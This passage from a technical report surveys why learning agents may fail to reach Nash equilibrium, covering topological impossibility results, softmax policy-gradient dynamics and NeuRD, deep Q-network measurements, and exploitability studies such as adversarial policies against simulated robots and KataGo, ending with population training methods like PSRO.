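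### A game in which convergence fails for any smooth rule

Milionis and colleagues asked whether a learning rule could reach equilibrium in every game if it had unlimited time and computing power and had access to everyone's payoffs. They required only that the rule be deterministic and memoryless, so that the current joint strategy alone determines the next, and continuous, so that nearby joint strategies lead to nearby next ones.

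They first needed a definition of convergence that rules out all cycling, including cycles that arise only through small errors, so they used chain recurrence. A joint strategy is chain recurrent if learners who start there and follow the rule can return to it with the help of occasional jumps, no matter how small the jumps must be. When gradient learners circle in Matching Pennies, every point on their path is chain recurrent. If friction makes them spiral inwards, only the equilibrium is chain recurrent, because sufficiently small jumps can't make up for the inward motion.

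Charles Conley proved that every path of a dynamical system approaches the chain recurrent set, and that some quantity falls steadily along every path outside this set. Milionis and colleagues therefore define a learning rule as converging to the Nash equilibria of a game if its chain recurrent points are exactly those equilibria.

They then looked at a game with three actions per player, which Kohlberg and Mertens had devised in 1986:

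| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row: C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The pure equilibria, with Row's action first, are AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA. Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, by one player's action. That player earns the same either way, so every mixture of two neighbours is also an equilibrium. The equilibria form a closed six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of joint strategies.

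If a rule converged to this loop in the required sense, it would eventually carry every joint strategy into a narrow tube around the loop. A rubber sheet whose edge runs once around the loop fits into the space of joint strategies, because that space has no holes. The rule would move the whole sheet into the tube, with its edge still running once around. But a tube around a loop has a hole through the middle, so no sheet inside it can have such an edge, and therefore no such rule can exist.

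Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, which represents the holes in a set as algebraic objects. The loop has a hole and the whole strategy space does not, so their indices differ. If every path led to the loop, the indices would have to match. Any rule that makes the loop an attractor must therefore have some starting points that don't lead to it. If the rule is also reversible, meaning that each state has a unique past, those starting points include a fixed point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

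The theorem depends on the strict definition. A rule that moves the players straight towards AA, and stops at any equilibrium it meets, reaches an equilibrium from every starting point. But it violates the definition, because a tiny push off BB sends the players through a long series of non-equilibrium strategies to AA, and small jumps along the loop can then take them back to BB, which makes all the strategies along the way chain recurrent.

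### Approximate equilibria

The obstacle remains even if players accept approximate equilibria that allow fairly large mistakes. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Milionis and colleagues computed the set of joint strategies at which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. This set is a thickened loop whose hole closes only when ε is somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. On the payoffs in the table, an ε of 0.09 corresponds to 0.27 per round.

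The result also holds for games with similar payoffs. If we change every payoff slightly at random, the exact equilibria no longer form a loop, but the approximate ones still do as long as the changes are much smaller than ε. The set of such games has positive volume, so a game with random payoffs has some chance of being in it.

The theorem applies only to learning rules whose chain recurrent points are exactly the approximate equilibria. The rubber-sheet argument shows that no rule can bring players into the thickened loop from every starting point and never let them leave. In a slightly altered game, a rule could still lead players from every starting point to one exact equilibrium, provided that some paths leave the loop and cross the middle on the way.

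### Equilibria exist, but the path to them may be hard to compute

Biggar and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original theorem, narrowed what it implies. They start from the fact that the Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate. A two-player game is non-degenerate if a mixed strategy that uses k actions never has more than k best replies. In the table above, Row has two best replies, A and C, when Column plays only A. Almost any random change to the payoffs breaks such ties, so almost all games are non-degenerate. But ties arise naturally in games with several moves, because two plans earn the same payoff if they differ only in a situation that never comes up.

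Every non-degenerate game has learning rules that converge to equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues describe two families of them. Rules in the first family pick one equilibrium and move the players straight towards it. Rules in the second use the fact that a non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. They cut the strategy space into slabs, with every second equilibrium on a cut and one of the others inside each slab. Players on a cut move towards the equilibrium there, and players inside a slab move towards the equilibrium inside it. Near the cuts, the rules blend the two directions to keep the motion continuous.

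However, players would need to know the equilibria to follow either rule. For the first family, Biggar and colleagues prove that computing a single step is as hard as finding an equilibrium. The equilibrium lies on the line in the step's direction, and they have an efficient method for finding any equilibrium on a given line, so computing the step efficiently would imply P = PPAD. For the second family, computing the step efficiently would let someone test whether a game has more than one equilibrium, by picking a random point and checking whether the line from it passes through an equilibrium. That test is NP-hard, so randomised algorithms could then efficiently solve every problem in NP, a large class that includes many difficult search problems.

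Another theorem covers any convergent rule with a progress measure, a quantity that changes in one direction at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If both the rule and the measure were easy to compute in every game, finding an equilibrium would reduce to a local search that keeps improving the measure. Biggar and colleagues show that the complexity classes PPAD and CLS would then be equal, which most researchers think is false.

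They could not prove that every convergent rule is hard to compute. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if some rule converges to equilibrium in every game and each of its steps is easy to compute, then P = PPAD. The hardness of finding equilibria doesn't prove the conjecture, because such a rule could take exponentially many steps to converge.

Biggar and colleagues also explain why the conjecture may be hard to prove. A natural strategy would be to treat the unknown rule as a black box, ask for its steps at various points and use the answers to find an equilibrium. They show that an adversary could answer with tiny steps from a standard rule that anyone can compute. For any choice of a reasonable number of points, there are games in which these answers would reveal nothing useful but would still be consistent with a rule that converges. A proof would therefore need a different kind of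 argument.

### Rules that search at random

The topological argument doesn't apply to rules that use chance. In the simplest such rule, all players draw new strategies at random until none of them could gain much by deviating, and then they stop. Every game has at least one equilibrium, and the joint strategies close to it are approximate equilibria, so the players will almost certainly draw one eventually.

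In Matching Pennies, a random pair of strategies has exploitability of at most 0.04 with probability 0.0008, so the search takes 1,250 draws on average. Reducing the tolerance to 0.004 raises the average to 125,000. In a larger game with ten free probabilities instead of two, the same tenfold reduction would typically require about ten billion times as many draws.

This simple version needs a signal that shows everyone whether anyone is dissatisfied. According to Milionis and colleagues, Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that even an uncoupled random rule can reach approximate equilibria almost certainly. But randomness does not remove the computational limit, because a random rule that was efficient and reliably fast in all games would give an efficient randomised method for the problems in PPAD.

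The theorem by Milionis and colleagues also does not cover rules with memory, such as optimistic learning, which remembers the last gradient, and Q-learning, whose estimates contain more information than the current policy. Nobody has shown that memory is enough to guarantee convergence in every game, and Andrade and colleagues state that no known learning algorithm provably finds equilibria in general games.

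### What a developer can conclude

Each of these theorems shows that in some game a learning rule fails to reach equilibrium or reaches it slowly. Deployed agents may face a task that is nothing like that game, so the theorems don't imply that a particular group of agents will fail to reach equilibrium. Two trading agents with exactly opposed interests might converge under optimistic learning, and agents in a potential game might converge under plain gradient updates with small enough steps.

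The results undermine any claim that agents will reach equilibrium just because they learn well. A developer who relies on equilibrium has to show that the agents' incentives form a game in a class with a convergence guarantee, and that the learning rule and step size meet the guarantee's conditions. This is harder if outsiders can join the system, because a third participant can turn a convergent two-player game into one like the three-player example. The developer can instead estimate how exploitable the trained policies are, without any general theorem about the learning rule.

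Progress measures have similar limits. In a zero-sum game, the KL divergence from equilibrium falls steadily under suitable rules, but an auditor can calculate it only if the equilibrium is already known. The theorem about progress measures makes it unlikely that any single, easily computed measure would work for every game.

Most of the guarantees also assume that agents adjust their action probabilities directly. Training adjusts a neural policy's weights instead, and a game that is monotone in the probabilities may not be monotone in the weights. Andrade and colleagues cite Letcher's simple example of a game, from a broader class with smooth losses, in which no reasonable gradient-based method can be expected to converge.

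## What neural networks add to the dynamics

A game assigns payoffs to strategies, but training a neural policy changes its weights, and a small step in the weights can be a large step in strategy or no step at all. Suppose Row's probability of heads, x, depends on a single weight w. Gradient learning changes w in proportion to how steeply Row's payoff rises with w. By the chain rule, that slope is dx/dw times the payoff advantage of heads over tails. The change in w then alters x, which brings in dx/dw a second time:

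dx/dt = (dx/dw)² × (payoff advantage of heads)

The advantage comes from the game, and the squared factor comes from the network. With one weight, the factor scales the speed of learning but can't reverse its direction. If dx/dw is zero, learning stops no matter how large the advantage is. With many weights and many situations, the factor becomes a matrix and can change the direction too.

### Slow recovery of abandoned actions

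Most neural policies end in a softmax, which turns the network's final scores, or logits, into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. If the only parameter is the log-odds of heads, dx/dw equals x(1 − x), so

dx/dt = x²(1 − x)² × (payoff advantage of heads)

The replicator equation has x(1 − x) in place of the squared term. At x = 0.5, policy gradient is four times slower than the replicator equation, which a larger step size would fix. At x = 0.01, it is about 100 times slower. The table shows how long, in the equations' time units, an action takes to reach a probability of 50% when it earns 1 more than its alternative.

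| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

The comparison is fairer if both learners start with the same history, because policy gradient also abandons actions slowly. With two actions, an action that loses for 1,000 units of time and then wins by the same margin takes about 1,000 units to recover under either rule. With more actions, the recovery times can differ. Suppose one of n actions earns 1 and the rest earn −1, and then the winner swaps payoffs with one of the others. Under the replicator equation, recovery still takes about as long as the first phase lasted. Under policy gradient, after a long first phase, it takes about n/2 times as long, or 1.5 times for three actions and 5 times for ten.

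Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, tested such a case in Matching Pennies. A fixed opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner saw what every action would have earned, and it had a third action that forfeited the round. By the estimate above, policy gradient needs 1.5 × 40% = 60% of the rounds to recover, which is all the time that remains. Consistent with this estimate, policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Without the third action, its regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Hedge's regret stayed almost constant with or without the third action.

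With three or more actions, a softmax learner can at first move away from its best action. Say three actions earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and the policy plays them 2%, 68% and 30% of the time. Policy gradient raises the middle action's logit so much faster than the best action's that the best action's probability initially falls. In *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which starting policies have this problem. They also proved that a learner facing a fixed opponent eventually reaches a best response. But according to the journal version, *The evolutionary dynamics of soft-max policy gradient in multi-agent settings* (2025), an adversary that can change its play can make the learner's current policy, whatever it is, one of these starting policies, and then exploit the delay in reaching a best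 response.

The softmax also weakens the guarantee about averages from earlier in this report. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, Hennes and colleagues found that the time-averaged policy approached the Nash equilibrium under the replicator equation but levelled off some distance from it under softmax policy gradient.

### Neural replicator dynamics

The correction that Hennes and colleagues propose changes one line of the algorithm. Plain policy gradient changes the weights by

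step size × Σ (advantage of each action) × (gradient of its probability)

Neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD, uses the gradient of the logit instead:

step size × Σ (advantage of each action) × (gradient of its logit)

This removes the extra factor. If the policy is a table of logits for one situation, NeuRD is identical to Hedge, and in the limit of small steps it follows the replicator equation. It therefore has Hedge's regret guarantee, but it also circles as Hedge does.

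For this reason, when Hennes and colleagues trained networks, they added a penalty of the kind Perolat and colleagues use, so that the current policies would converge without averaging. They compared NeuRD with plain policy gradient in two small poker games and a bidding card game, with 12 to 2,124 distinct situations per game. Each policy was a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, and they trained 40 random initialisations per rule. Every 330,000 iterations, they reversed the sign of the rewards without resetting the policies. NeuRD reached lower exploitability than policy gradient in all three games and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

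Under NeuRD, the logit of a losing action keeps falling at a steady rate, so after a long losing spell it has to rise a long way to recover. Hennes and colleagues limit this problem by discarding updates that would push a logit beyond a set bound. The proof that NeuRD approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games applies to averaged policies stored in tables, so the results with networks are experimental.

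### One set of weights for every situation

Unlike a table, a neural network usually can't change an agent's behaviour in one situation without affecting others, because the same weights serve many situations. Suppose the log-odds of an action are z₁ = c + w₁ in one situation and z₂ = c + w₂ in another, with the weight c shared. A gradient step on experience from the first situation changes c and w₁ by the same amount, so z₂ moves half as far as z₁. If the agent meets the first situation a hundred times as often as the second, its behaviour in the second may depend mostly on what it learned in the first.

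Circling can spread in the same way. If the first situation is a round of Matching Pennies against another learner, c swings back and forth, and the agent's behaviour in the second situation swings with it, even if the best action there never changes. Analysing the two situations as separate games would miss this.

Measurements on single agents suggest that such side effects are large. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) examined deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate Q-values, as they learned Atari games. After a single gradient update, the highest-rated action typically changed in about 10% of all states. This churn acts as a form of exploration, and the agents could learn even without deliberate random exploration. An agent learning against such a network would face an opponent whose behaviour changes in many situations after every update, mostly for reasons unrelated to the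 opponent's incentives in those situations. The study did not train agents against each other, so the size of this effect in games is unknown.

### Fixed points that are not Nash equilibria

In a one-shot game, an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own action probabilities, so if no small change of strategy helps, no large change helps either. This isn't true of changes to a neural network's weights. Suppose the log-odds of a winning action depend on a weight as z = 3w − w³. Gradient learning from w = 0 climbs to w = 1 and stops there, with the action's probability at 88%, because any small change in either direction lowers z. Yet w = −3 would give z = 18 and a probability of almost 100%.

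A joint setting of weights from which no agent can gain by a small change of its own is a local Nash equilibrium. It can be far from an equilibrium of the game itself. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, proved that gradient learners can also settle at points that aren't even local equilibria. Here is an example. Row controls a parameter p, Column controls q, and the game is zero-sum, with Row's payoff equal to ½p² − 2pq + q². Gradient learning gives

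dp/dt = p − 2q,  dq/dt = 2p − 2q

If Column stays at q = 0, p = 0 is Row's worst choice, and moving in either direction would gain it ½p². But if Row drifts to p = 0.1, Column's gradient pushes q upwards. Once q exceeds half of p, Row's own gradient turns negative and pulls p back. The pair spirals in to p = q = 0, even though Row could gain by moving away alone.

This requires Row's payoff to curve upwards in Row's own parameter, so it can't happen if the agents directly adjust their action probabilities in a one-shot game. Networks can create that curvature, but the theorem doesn't show how often trained networks stop at such points.

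Some unstable fixed points still delay learning. In a two-layer network with log-odds z = w₁w₂, the gradient is zero when both weights are zero, so the policy stays at 50% regardless of the payoffs. A small disturbance restarts learning, but slowly at first. Training can also end at a policy with no randomness left. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026) cites earlier findings that actor-critic methods, which combine a policy gradient with learned value estimates, often converge to deterministic and suboptimal outcomes.

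### Linear-quadratic games

Gradient learning can also fail to reach an equilibrium even when every fixed point is a true Nash equilibrium. The evidence comes from linear-quadratic games, a standard model of several controllers acting on one machine. The machine's state is a list of numbers, and the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' inputs. Each player gets its input by multiplying the state by a set of weights, which make up its policy. The player's cost adds up squares of the state and of its inputs over time.

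Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that every fixed point of policy gradient in these games is an equilibrium, as long as the policies keep the controlled system stable. They then looked for games whose equilibrium is a saddle point of learning, which attracts paths from some directions and repels them in others. Players who start at random near such an equilibrium have zero probability of reaching it, however small their steps.

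To see how common this is, they generated two-player games with two state variables and two weights per player, drawing 1,000 random machines for each setting of the other parameters. Between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids, depending on the setting. These results are better as evidence that such games are easy to find than as an estimate of how common they are. In two of their three sweeps, they report such equilibria in at least 5% of games at every setting, but they report none in the third, even though the ranges they give for the three sweeps overlap.

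In two of the games, Mazumdar and colleagues started both players close to the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. The players moved away and settled into limit cycles. In the first game, the fastest-growing deviation from equilibrium initially grows by about 1% per update, doubling in about 66 updates. The time average of the players' weights did not approach the equilibrium either, although averaging does recover the equilibrium when learners circle it in two-player zero-sum games. Mazumdar and colleagues note that this kind of equilibrium cannot occur in zero-sum linear-quadratic games, where policy gradient does converge locally.

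These policies have only four weights between them and no hidden layers, and the players know their exact gradients. The failure therefore doesn't depend on noise or on the complexity of neural networks. Mazumdar and colleagues expect it to persist in more complex settings but did not test any.

### Learning from old data

Deep Q-networks introduce delays as well. They usually train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. If the buffer holds the last 10,000 rounds, the average sample is 5,000 rounds old. They also use a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the estimate of future return in the Q-learning target. A copy refreshed every 1,000 updates is on average 500 updates out of date.

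Even a short delay can destabilise circling learners. Suppose the two gradient learners in Matching Pennies react to each other's strategies from a time d ago:

da/dt = 4b(t − d),  db/dt = −4a(t − d)

Without the delay, the players stay on a circle. With a delay of 1% of a lap, the circle grows by about 48% every lap, even with infinitely small steps. The extragradient method works by reacting to where the players are heading, and a delay has the opposite effect because the players react to where they used to be.

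Large buffers also smooth out the noise in sampled payoffs and slow the agents down. A buffer that kept all past experience would bring Q-learning close to fictitious play, in which agents repeat the same action for longer and longer runs. So a designer who changes the buffer length to improve training may also change the period and size of the cycles.

### Measurements on deep Q-networks

Rudd-Jones and colleagues measured the learning dynamics of networks directly. They trained independent deep Q-networks, so each agent had its own network and treated the others as part of its environment. Four of their five environments were one-shot games with two actions: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, the Stag Hunt and Chicken (where each player does best by standing firm while the other yields). In the fifth, Simple Spread, three agents move around a plane and try to cover a set of landmarks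 without colliding.

Four diagnostics were applied to the record of each agent's parameters. The stationary distribution shows which states the agents visit after an initial period, and the size of its covariance matrix summarises how widely they range. The largest Lyapunov exponent is estimated by finding two moments when the agents were in nearly the same state and measuring how fast the paths from those moments separate. A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which the agents were in nearly the same state, so regular cycles appear as evenly spaced diagonal lines. The correlation dimension describes the shape of the set of states the agents visit. It is 0 for a point, 1 for a closed loop, and often a fraction above 1 for a chaotic attractor.

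The table gives the results over 8 random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Environment | Dimension | Largest exponent | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 1.154 ± 0.075 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 2.351 ± 0.103 |
| Chicken | 0.760 ± 0.034 | about 0 | 0.118 ± 0.022 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.628 ± 0.050 | about 0 | 0.553 ± 0.068 |
| Simple Spread | 0.441 ± 0.064 | about 0 | 0.956 ± 0.015 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.438 ± 0.042 | about 0 | 0.102 ± 0.041 |

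Matching Pennies stands out on every measure, as theory would suggest, but the kind of motion it shows is less clear. Rudd-Jones and colleagues treat a positive exponent as evidence of chaos and a fractional dimension above 1 as a sign of it. Matching Pennies is chaotic by those criteria, and its exponent of 0.039 would mean that small differences grow tenfold in about 59 steps. Yet they describe the result as consistent with cyclical behaviour, and their recurrence plot supports this with regularly spaced diagonals.

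Noise could reconcile the two. When two stretches of a noisy run start from almost the same state, different random events quickly push them apart until they differ by the usual amount of noise. The method measures this as exponential separation even if the system would settle down without noise. It is also unlikely to produce a negative exponent for agents that jitter around a fixed point, because neighbouring states are already about as close as the noise allows. That may be why the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the researchers interpret as a stable fixed point, has an exponent near zero. A cleaner test would start two copies from slightly different weights and give both the same random numbers. If they still separated exponentially, noise could not be the cause.

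The dimension doesn't distinguish a fixed point from a cycle either. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret a dimension of 0.438 in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a fixed point and 0.441 in Simple Spread as a noise-sustained cycle, relying on the larger spread and the recurrence plot to tell them apart. But spread depends on the units of the parameters. The covariance matrix of two probabilities can't have a norm above 0.5, so the norm of 2.351 in Matching Pennies must describe other parameters. How much the agents' behaviour varied is therefore unknown.

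Different parameters can also produce the same behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that explored by occasionally acting at random converged to one of two fixed points, although the game has only one equilibrium. Two sets of Q-values that both rate defection highest would be separate fixed points with the same policy.

### Problems with the printed games

The published payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma appears to have its labels swapped. Two players who choose C earn 1 each, two who choose D earn 3 each, and a lone C earns 5 against D. C is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does, so it would normally be called defection. If only the labels are wrong, the finding that agents mostly end at mutual defection still holds. The description of the Stag Hunt also conflicts with its printed payoffs. It calls hare the risk-dominant choice, but against a partner who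 chooses at random, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 1.5.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues also compare their agents with the replicator equation, on the grounds that policy gradient reduces to it, and cite a 2025 paper by Bernasconi and colleagues. But that paper describes the softmax dynamics as having a structure "significantly different from that of the replicator". The plots in the comparison wouldn't reveal this, because in Matching Pennies the two rules differ much more in speed than in path. Softmax policy gradient keeps 1/(x(1 − x)) + 1/(y(1 − y)) constant in that game, so it also follows closed loops. If the players start by showing heads 90% and 50% of the time, the loop later passes through a point where both show heads 84% of the time, compared with 82% for the replicator equation.

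### When stability is the wrong target

The motion depended on the discount factor and the amount of exploration. In Matching Pennies, cycling faded as the discount factor approached 1. When random exploration decayed to zero, the exponent and the dimension also went to zero, which the researchers interpret as convergence to a fixed point. Small amounts of exploration produced cycles, which blurred with larger amounts.

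At the fixed point without exploration, both players use pure strategies unless their action ratings are exactly tied, because a deep Q-network that doesn't explore always takes its highest-rated action. In Matching Pennies, every pair of pure strategies has an exploitability of 2, the maximum. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest using the exponent and the dimension as control targets, for example by rewarding agents for lowering them. In this game, such a reward could favour the most exploitable outcome, so anyone who used it would also need to measure exploitability.

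### What the measurements leave open about large networks

Rudd-Jones and colleagues don't report the size of their networks, their learning rates, the length of the replay buffer or how often they updated the target network. Readers therefore can't tell which of these produced the cycles, or whether larger networks would make the cycles grow or shrink. The only environment with many states is cooperative, so the agents have less incentive to chase one another than in a competitive task.

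The methods also become less reliable as networks grow. The number of samples needed to estimate a dimension rises steeply with the dimension, and the recorded runs contain about 14,000 time steps. Compressing millions of weights to a few numbers can make distinct states look identical, so a drifting network can appear to have returned to an earlier state. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to such projections and to how much of the early run they discard. For large networks, recording how the agents act in a fixed set of test situations would avoid part of the problem, because the record would describe policies instead of weights.

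## How far trained neural policies are from equilibrium

Exploitability measures how far trained policies are from equilibrium, even when the equilibrium is unknown. Computing it requires only best responses to those policies, but these are hard to find in large games. Researchers looking for best responses have found policies that play better than any human but lose almost every game to a weak opponent trained to beat them. In some smaller two-player games, well-tuned training now produces policies much closer to equilibrium.

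### Exact and trained best responses

In a small game, a program can compute a best response exactly. It holds the opponent's policy fixed and works backwards from the end of the game. In each situation that the player can distinguish, it picks the action with the highest expected payoff, weighting each hidden state by how likely the opponent's policy makes it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports this calculation for five board and dice games with between 6 and 27 million such situations. It takes less than two minutes on an ordinary computer. Earlier studies had reported exact figures only for games with fewer than 25,000 situations.

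Go and simulated robot tasks have far too many possible situations to calculate exactly how far a policy is from equilibrium. Researchers instead freeze the policy and train an opponent against it. Because the frozen policy doesn't change, any standard single-agent learning algorithm can train the opponent.

Apart from sampling error, the trained opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because a true best response gains at least as much. If the opponent gains nothing, the policy may be hard to exploit, or the search may have failed. More powerful searches can raise the bound. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that learns a best response with the help of tree search. It also describes a method that needs less compute, which trains no opponent and looks for situations in which a policy plays badly.

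### Winning without standing up

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to contests between simulated robots, including a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. Other researchers had trained the robots' policies in self-play against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each policy and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary had no access to the frozen policy's weights.

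In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The blocker from the original training won 47% of games against the runner. The adversary won 86%. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, replacing the original blocker with the adversary raises the blocking side's expected payoff from −0.06 to 0.72. The exploitability of the original pair was therefore at least 0.78, out of a possible 2.

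Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the adversarial blocker's position with a fixed value to find out why the runner fell. The blinded runner won 99% of games, so the blocker must have been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat it.

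In sumo, the trained adversaries won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two of the three humanoid wrestlers, a smaller share than existing opponents won. A best response would do at least as well as any existing opponent, so the training had not found one.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But the runner lost its ability to play against the original blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, although the original blocker still won 57% of games, compared with 48% before the retraining. New adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, this time by tripping the runners.

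### Attacks on KataGo

The robots' policies were small, and nobody had compared their performance with people's. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that adversaries trained against it won more than 97% of their games with it, even though amateur players beat the same adversaries easily.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the main attack, the cyclic exploit. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

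From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary, but the adversary overcame this defence after further training. Overcoming it took more computing power per unit of win rate than attacking an undefended network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* therefore considered it plausible that, with much more of this defensive training, KataGo would take too much computing power to exploit.

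*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this on KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. By then the developers had added positions that online players had discovered, and the share of training games starting from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. New adversaries still beat the defended networks. One won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with a different trick, which got KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. KataGo searched 512 positions per move in those games, and the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more. A human expert could copy the attacks.

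KataGo is still in wide use. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) calls it a state-of-the-art open-source program and cites the attacks as evidence that it is imperfect. Both this paper and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* refer to earlier attacks, so neither settles how exploitable the newest networks are.

### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

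An agent can have a high win rate and still be highly exploitable, because win rate averages over the opponents it meets, while exploitability depends on the opponent best able to beat it. Suppose an agent has a flaw that appears only after its opponent makes 20 particular choices, and an ordinary opponent makes each of them half the time. The flaw then appears in about one game in a million and has almost no effect on the agent's win rate, but an opponent that knows the 20 choices can exploit it in every game.

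Self-play may never expose such a flaw, because the agent's opponents are copies of itself and tend to avoid the same lines of play. Searching further ahead helps only partly, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The flaws can also be basic. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* mentions that another strong program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that novices learn early on.

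The attacks on KataGo are strong evidence that it is far from equilibrium, but they don't show that cycling is the cause. In Go, players take turns and see the whole board, so an optimal player doesn't need to randomise. The explanation therefore need not involve the rotation around mixed equilibria described earlier in this report. KataGo could be failing because its network generalises badly to positions that its training games rarely reached.

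### Games shaped like spinning tops

A game is transitive if its strategies can be ranked so that a higher-ranked one always beats a lower-ranked one. Gleave and colleagues' results for a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker contain a cycle, so no ranking fits them, even though the game looks transitive. The adversary beats the normal runner in 86% of games, the normal runner beats the original blocker in 53%, the original blocker beats the blinded runner in 78%, and the blinded runner beats the adversary in 99%.

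In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed picturing a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because nearly everything beats a terrible strategy, and narrow at the tip because near-perfect play leaves little room for variety. It is wide in the middle, where there are many styles with different strengths and weaknesses. Strategies sampled from several real games had roughly this shape.

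A simple example shows how an agent can get stuck in the wide part. Suppose each strategy has a skill level and one of three styles, which beat one another like rock, paper and scissors. Using the style that beats an opponent's is worth 1 point, and each extra level of skill is worth 0.1. If each round of training allows only one change, an agent that trains against its latest version will always change its style. After three rounds, it is back at its original style and no more skilled than before. Against an equal mix of all three styles, changing style gains nothing on average, so the agent improves its skill instead.

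If hundreds of styles at the agent's level beat one another in cycles, the training opponents have to cover those styles. Beating the previous version is therefore weak evidence of progress, and tournaments between a few agents can be misleading. Rudolph and colleagues cite such cycles as one reason head-to-head results are hard to interpret.

### Training against populations

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, used a population of this kind. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that it had reached Grandmaster level, the highest rank for human players. Its training league contained main agents and exploiters. The main agents played against current and past members of the league, and more often against those that beat them. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Frozen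 copies of the exploiters stayed in the league, so the main agents had to remain able to beat old attacks. Training therefore included a search for best responses, but it could only protect against weaknesses that an exploiter found.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in 2017, do this more systematically. The method keeps a list of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

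1. Play the listed policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a one-shot game in which each player chooses a policy from its list, and solve that game, for instance for a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a best response to the resulting mixture of policies.
4. Add the best response to the list.

With exact best responses and Nash equilibria, this is the double oracle algorithm, which is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. But the policies can remain highly exploitable along the way. For example, if both players start rock-paper-scissors with only rock, the best response is paper, and the equilibrium between rock and paper is for both to always play paper. Exploitability is still 2, the maximum, because each player could gain 1 by switching to scissors. It falls to zero only once the list includes scissors. A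 game with longer cycles may take many rounds before the list contains every strategy needed for equilibrium, and each round requires a complete training run.

In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) changed how a variant of PSRO solves its simplified game. They used perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it also requires sensible play in situations the players don't expect to reach. This gave better models of games with complex hidden information than Nash equilibrium did.

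### Policies that only fit their training partners

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents depend on the particular partners they trained with. They ran the same training several times with different random seeds, then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run. Joint policy correlation compares the average return D of pairs that trained together with the average return O of pairs from different runs:

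proportional loss = (D − O)/D

In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by tagging each other, independently trained pairs earned a return of 30.44 on one small map. Pairing agents from different runs reduced the return to 20.03, a loss of 34%. On another map, the return fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 72%. In an apple-gathering game, the loss was only 0.3%. Lanctot and colleagues reduced the losses on the two Laser Tag maps to about 6% and 15% by training agents against mixtures of policies with a scaled-up version of PSRO.

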